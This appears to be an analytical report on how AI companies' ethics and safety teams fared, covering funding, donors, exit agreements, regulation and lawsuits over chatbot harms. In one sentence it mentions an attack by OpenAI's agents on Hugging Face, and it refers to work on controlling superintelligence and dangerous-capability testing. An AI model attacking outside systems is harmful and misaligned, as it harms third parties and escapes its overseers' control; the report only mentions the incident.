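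A program can also get a fairly high main score on R-Judge without any judgement. The score combines precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records it catches. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

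Some safety improvements come with gains in capability, which makes them easy to sell within a company, but much of the rest has to compete for money and time. It is therefore risky to generalize about safety as a whole.

### Costly safety work

Long-range research can need far more computing power than RLHF did. The further training that produced InstructGPT needed less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, which might not help any customer for years. A manager with too few chips could easily justify approving the InstructGPT training and refusing the superintelligence research without being hostile to safety.

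A dangerous-capability test costs a company little unless a model fails it. The company may then have to delay or cancel a product after spending heavily on training. Ren and colleagues found that models' weapons knowledge rises steeply with general ability, so such a test is more likely to find a problem in a better product. An ethics review also costs little unless it finds a problem that could delay or stop a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed someone who joined a major project three months before its launch and heard that it would ship whatever the review found.

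### Google DeepMind's move into production

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team has survived the whole period, and its work has become more practical. Shah and Farquhar write that the team now concentrates more on "landing things in production", which means getting its methods into the models and systems that Google runs. Its work with the Gemini teams now has its own research area, Deep Alignment, whose members choose problems they expect to matter for future systems.

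Its interpretability researchers moved toward more practical work too. Two years earlier they had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. After mostly disappointing results on practical tasks, they shifted most of their effort to other work, including the misuse detectors that Google now uses in Gemini.

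Shah and Farquhar give safety reasons for the change. Besides the similarity between current and future models, they point out that early choices may have lasting effects, for instance on whether later models continue to reason in language that people can read. They add that if progress is very fast, a near-future version of Gemini might itself be doing AI research, and the team would have to align it without waiting for a better theory.

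These are good reasons, and people who expect rapid progress would find them persuasive at a university as well as at Google. The work these reasons support is also the work a product team would find most useful. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered, but the team still does some research remote from the product. It studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them, and has a group working on the theory of agents and their goals. It would probably have dropped both if it had simply become a support service for Gemini.

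The shift may help the team survive, since Google would now lose methods it relies on if the team were closed. It could also make the team easier to split up, because the usual argument for embedding specialists in product teams is more convincing when they already spend their days working with those teams.

### Which tasks survived

If companies kept what was useful to them, a team's usefulness should better predict whether its tasks continued than whether the team did. A company that values a task can give it to someone else, and the more a product group values the task, the more it will want its own people to do it. A central team may therefore become unnecessary because its work is useful.

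Calling a task useful because it survived would be circular, so the assessments of usefulness in the table below are based, as far as possible, on what managers could have known beforehand.

| Task | Expected benefit to products | What happened to the task | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF at OpenAI | High: people strongly preferred the results | Became a standard method | Leike's later team, Superalignment, dissolved |
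| Research on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI | None for years | Lost its own team and many of its researchers | Dissolved |
| Product reviews at Google | Moderate: fewer legal and publicity problems | Continued | Mostly transferred |
| Bias audits at Twitter | Moderate: found a fault in picture cropping | No announced plan to continue | Dismissed, except for one person |
| Dangerous-capability tests at OpenAI | Low: could delay a launch | Continued | Disputed |
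| Severe-risk work at Google DeepMind | Low: could delay a launch | Spread to many other teams | Survived |

RLHF and Google's product reviews fit the prediction well, because the companies kept the work while dissolving or moving the teams that did it. Superalignment fits in a different way. Its research had little commercial value and declined along with the team, although some former members continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI.

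The Twitter case is less informative because the new owner got rid of the ethics team in a hurry. The team's audits had found a real fault in a product, which should have counted in its favour, but usefulness can protect a team only if the person making the cuts knows about it and cares.

An ethics team could lose even when it made a commercial argument. The Microsoft team's memo about Bing Image Creator made a largely commercial case, as Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees would have advised, but the company was in a hurry to release the product and considered a possible scandal less urgent.

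Usefulness to the business does not explain what happened to dangerous-capability work. This work brings in no customers and can delay a company's most valuable products, so by that explanation it would have been among the first to be cut. At Google DeepMind, it instead grew from a job done largely inside one research team into a responsibility of many teams. OpenAI also kept testing for dangerous capabilities, whatever happened to its Preparedness team, and slowed down a model in August 2026 because of the results.

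These tests are arguably useful as insurance against a disaster that would ruin the company, and that is probably part of the explanation. But by that standard, almost any precaution is useful. Microsoft's ethics team also offered a form of insurance with its memo, and employees said the company turned down the main part of it.

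## Did it matter who outside the company backed each team?

Outside backers did more for people who left these teams than for the teams themselves. Academics, civil-rights groups, journalists and colleagues supported ethics staff. They could embarrass a company but seldom had money or legal power over it. Safety staff were backed by wealthy donors, by founders and directors who shared their worries, by investors willing to finance a rival and, from 2023, by governments. Safety researchers therefore had better places to go when they left, and lawmakers eventually made some of their work compulsory, but OpenAI still broke up its safety teams.

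### Protests at Google and Twitter

Shortly before she left Google, Timnit Gebru emailed colleagues, advising them to think about applying pressure from outside the company. Her example, in the copy Platformer published, was the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress that she believed had first forced technology companies to report the diversity of their staff.

The letter protesting Gebru's departure eventually had 2,695 signatures from Google employees and 4,302 from academics, campaigners and people elsewhere in the industry. According to Fortune, the signers wanted Jeff Dean and the others who had rejected her paper to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and they wanted Google Research to commit to academic freedom. Two weeks after Gebru left, a group of Google's AI researchers sent managers a longer list of demands. Eidelson and Bergen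 (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported that one demand was to remove Megan Kacholia, the vice president involved in the dispute, from their reporting line.

The protesters got part of what they wanted. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he was sorry Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" about their place at the company (SiliconANGLE, 2021). In February Google took the researchers out of Kacholia's reporting line. But it did not bring Gebru back, and it fired Margaret Mitchell the same month.

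The employees who signed were about 2 percent of the roughly 135,000 people at Google's parent company, and signing committed them to nothing. By contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days.

Amnesty International USA (2022) responded within a week to Twitter's dismissal of its human rights and machine-learning ethics teams. Michael Kleinman, who ran Amnesty's Silicon Valley work, argued that United Nations principles make companies responsible for respecting human rights, and that Twitter could hardly do so without staff to deal with abuse. He asked advertisers to consider the cuts when deciding whether to stay on the platform.

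This request made sense, since advertising brought in about nine tenths of Twitter's revenue. Many advertisers paused their spending, though mostly because they feared appearing beside abusive posts. Twitter is not known to have rebuilt either team. The new owner was willing to lose a great deal of money, so outsiders had little leverage over him.

### Donors and directors

Safety researchers had a wealthy funder before most of the company teams existed. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but the foundation instead proposed general support and an OpenAI board seat for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee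 safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money. It thought close involvement with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. It also wanted to be able to react if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected.

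Open Philanthropy disclosed that it already had close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. She was one of the directors who lost their seats after the board crisis.

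No ethics team is known to have had an outside backer on its company's board. A foundation could hardly have bought a seat on the board of Google, which made about $40 billion in profit in 2020. Ten million dollars a year mattered to OpenAI in 2017 because OpenAI was small, but that amount mattered much less once Microsoft had invested billions.

The leaders of these companies also shared the concern without outside funding. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei as signatories of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. A safety researcher at any of the three companies could therefore quote the chief executive when arguing about priorities. This was useful, but Altman's company dissolved Superalignment less than a year after he signed.

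Donations to safety work have since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

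Funding for ethics work started much lower. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021 with $3.7 million, about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* names the Ford and MacArthur foundations among its funders. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR to Advance Efforts* (2022) reports a further grant that year of nearly $200,000 to DAIR, and $300,000 to Black in AI, which supports Black researchers.

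A much larger sum came in October 2025, when ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that averages $100 million a year (Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025)). The MacArthur Foundation describes the members as supporters of the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, so research on bias will get only part of the money. Even if all of it went to ethics work, Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 would be three and a half times the programme's annual average, and its expected total for 2026 would be ten times that average.

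It is less clear that this money helps safety teams inside companies, because the recipients that Coefficient Giving describes are all independent. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who once led one of the two groups that became Google DeepMind's current safety team. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, will receive at least $70 million over two years.

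Coefficient Giving also thinks that many people now working at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has set up a programme to find and fund such founders. Donors who share a safety team's worries are therefore competing with the company for the team's members. The donors may be right that these people would achieve more outside, but better outside offers make it harder for a company to keep an experienced team together.

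### Separate academic colleagues

Both kinds of team also had colleagues in universities, who could hire their members or defend them in public, but the ethics teams' colleagues and the safety teams' colleagues were largely different people. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for any of 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

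They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Among specialists, 83.1 percent of the links joined two people in the same field. If specialists had picked their co-authors at random, the share would have been about 51 percent.

Roytburg and Miller report that more than four out of five collaborations were within one field, but the figure seems to leave out everyone who had published on both subjects. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety specialists' links and 68.2 percent of ethics specialists' links were within their own field. For every link between the fields, that implies about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1 percent, were within one field. This calculation counts only links between specialists, yet authors who had published on both subjects made up 51 percent of the network. Some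 of them may count as mixed only because of a stray keyword, but the fields are probably less separate than the figure suggests.

The study also found that a few people hold the fields together, with the best-connected 5 percent of authors on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Chains of co-authors usually run through prolific people, whatever the subject. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

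None of this shows what happened inside companies, because the study covers conference papers, leaves out companies' own technical reports, and does not compare employers. Co-authorship is also not evidence of a team's budget or of whom an executive listened to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose separate study found even less contact between the fields, left questions about institutions and incentives to sociologists and anthropologists. They did find 59 papers that tried to combine the two fields' concerns, nearly twice the number that attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack and less likely to look for common ground.

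The separation helps explain why one side's supporters did not defend the other. A safety researcher who had never written a paper with Gebru or her colleagues had no personal reason to sign a letter supporting her, and an ethics researcher in 2024 had little reason to defend Superalignment.

### Where people went

Gebru opened DAIR, a research institute, a year after she left Google, at first as a project of another non-profit. According to Tech Brew (2021), it planned to earn more of its income from consulting so it would depend less on donors. Gebru had written that the technology leaders who pushed out people like her also controlled big philanthropy, and that if she antagonised a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs too.

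Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Twitter's ethics team, also co-founded a non-profit, Humane Intelligence. But Margaret Mitchell stayed in the industry, joining Hugging Face, and her former manager, Samy Bengio, went to Apple.

Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, found large outside backers. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to safely build AI more intelligent than people. Investors put in $1 billion that year. By February 2025 the company was raising at least another $1 billion at a valuation of more than $30 billion, although it had no revenue (Fortune (2025)). Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Alphabet also agreed to sell the company access to its AI chips, less than a year after Sutskever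 left an OpenAI team that reportedly could not get enough computing power.

Investors in Safe Superintelligence were funding an AI developer rather than a safety team, probably mostly because of Sutskever's record of making AI more capable. DAIR had no product that could earn investors a large return, and even an ethics researcher as famous as Sutskever would have had trouble raising a billion dollars to audit other people's models.

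Less famous safety researchers could go to a competitor. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in the month he left OpenAI, to do similar work. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, notes that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic. Each time, OpenAI lost an expert to its main rival. Alex Hanna, by contrast, left Google for DAIR, which did not compete with Google.

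In principle, rivals' willingness to hire safety staff should have given them more bargaining power before they left, since their managers had good reason to keep them. There is little sign of this at OpenAI, where managers kept refusing Superalignment's requests for chips. Perhaps they doubted that Leike would leave, or that his research would help a competitor sell anything.

### Secrecy agreements

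In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). According to Quartz, documents showed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned, which for some people were worth millions of dollars.

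Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Gizmodo then reported that he and other executives had signed documents containing it. He could have signed without reading closely, so his signature does not prove that he lied, but it makes his explanation less convincing.

OpenAI gave way within about a week of the first report. It told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them. Journalists got a faster and more complete result than the thousands of people who had protested about Gebru. The concession was also easy to make, because dropping the clause did not delay a product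 or require any computing power.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not punish critics financially
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
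- let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

All four signers of the letter who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer to criticise the industry under his own name while employed at one of the companies. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter, though Mitchell had complained of his silence about her own dispute with Google.

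The letter covered present harms such as inequality and misinformation as well as extinction, but it made no specific allegation against a company. The only such allegation that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributed to Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter, was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but one would expect the same explanation if they had little to reveal.

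The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal. Ethics staff were slightly better protected, since discrimination in hiring or lending is often illegal. But similar agreements had kept some ethics staff from talking even to researchers such as Ali and colleagues.

### Laws and government institutes

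Governments started to support work on catastrophic risk in 2023. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, held the first AI Safety Summit in November and turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute that tests advanced models. The United States set up an institute too. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Three of them, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had cut ethics teams, and all three had published their plans by early 2025. The promise did not require companies to keep any particular team, and OpenAI signed a few days after news broke that it had dissolved its Superalignment team.

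Some of this work has since become compulsory:

| Rule | Harm | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic | Large developers publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Catastrophic, and large-scale manipulation | Makers of the most advanced models assess and reduce severe risks | Voluntary; published in July 2025 as a way to comply with the AI Act |
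| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mostly present | Makers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit check their data for bias | Originally due in August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Present | Employers get a yearly independent bias audit of software that screens candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |

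The rules on catastrophic risk apply to the few companies that have safety teams, and they require the work those teams do. A company that follows the EU code also has to give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. Such a clause would have helped Leike in 2023. Fairness rules often apply to other companies, such as the employer that buys a hiring tool or the small firm that built it on top of a larger company's model. A law like New York's creates work for auditors, but it doesn't give Google or OpenAI much reason to employ a central ethics team.

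SB 53 also turned part of the "right to warn" letter into law. It requires the largest developers to give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous reporting channel, and it forbids companies from punishing those staff for reporting a serious danger. Employees whose job is to look for bias have to rely on older laws.

These rules came too late to explain why safety teams grew in 2023, and the prospect of regulation did not protect the ethics teams. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which included requirements on bias, in April 2021. Six of the seven ethics teams lost their staff or independence after that.

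In 2025 the US government turned against fairness work. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as the law allowed, rules against "disparate impact", meaning practices that disadvantage a group even without intent to discriminate. These rules are the legal basis for audits that compare, for example, how often a bank's model turns down men and women. In July an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" required agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to neutrality. A company that advertised its work on bias now risked displeasing the federal government, a very large customer.

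The word "safety" also lost favour, but the work it described fared much better. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to study whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Work on catastrophic risk, unlike the auditing of loan models, could be described as national security, which politicians of all parties support.

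The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is the most direct support a government has given company teams. The White House added a deadline on 3 December, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and companies that already have safety staff may not need to change much. A team that exists to satisfy a government is harder to close, but the company still decides how many people work on it and whether to listen to them.

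### Families in court

People rarely sue over a model's bias, because someone it turns down for a loan usually can't see how it treated other applicants. The families of people harmed by chatbots, however, know who was hurt and often have a record of the conversations.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son had become attached to one of the chatbots before he died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

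The companies changed their products while these cases were still going on, and the changes were much larger than those ethics staff had spent years trying to persuade product teams to accept. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. California also passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

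The Raines also connected the two kinds of harm in their complaint. They accused OpenAI of rushing tests of its GPT-4o model to beat a rival to market, and cited Sutskever's resignation the day after the launch as evidence. Sutskever had led a team that worried about superintelligence, so his departure is weak evidence about a chatbot's effect on a teenager. But a lawyer can use it to suggest that the company had stopped listening to its own specialists, which the company then has to answer in court.

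The lawsuits did not clearly make any team more secure. Andrea Vallone, OpenAI's head of mental-health research, left a few months after the Raine family sued the company. The families who sued wanted compensation and a safer product, and OpenAI could offer both without promising to keep a team.

### OpenAI's former staff and the attorneys general

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees tried to influence the company through Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused it of betraying its non-profit mission. Through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, they asked the judge to accept a brief arguing that OpenAI was abandoning the non-profit roots that had attracted them to it (Fortune (2025)). One of them had since joined Anthropic, which made it easy for OpenAI to question their motives. Musk was an even more awkward ally because he had founded a rival AI company.

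The following month OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control of the business after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees had argued for much the same thing, but they could only ask a judge to read their brief. The attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the company's plans.
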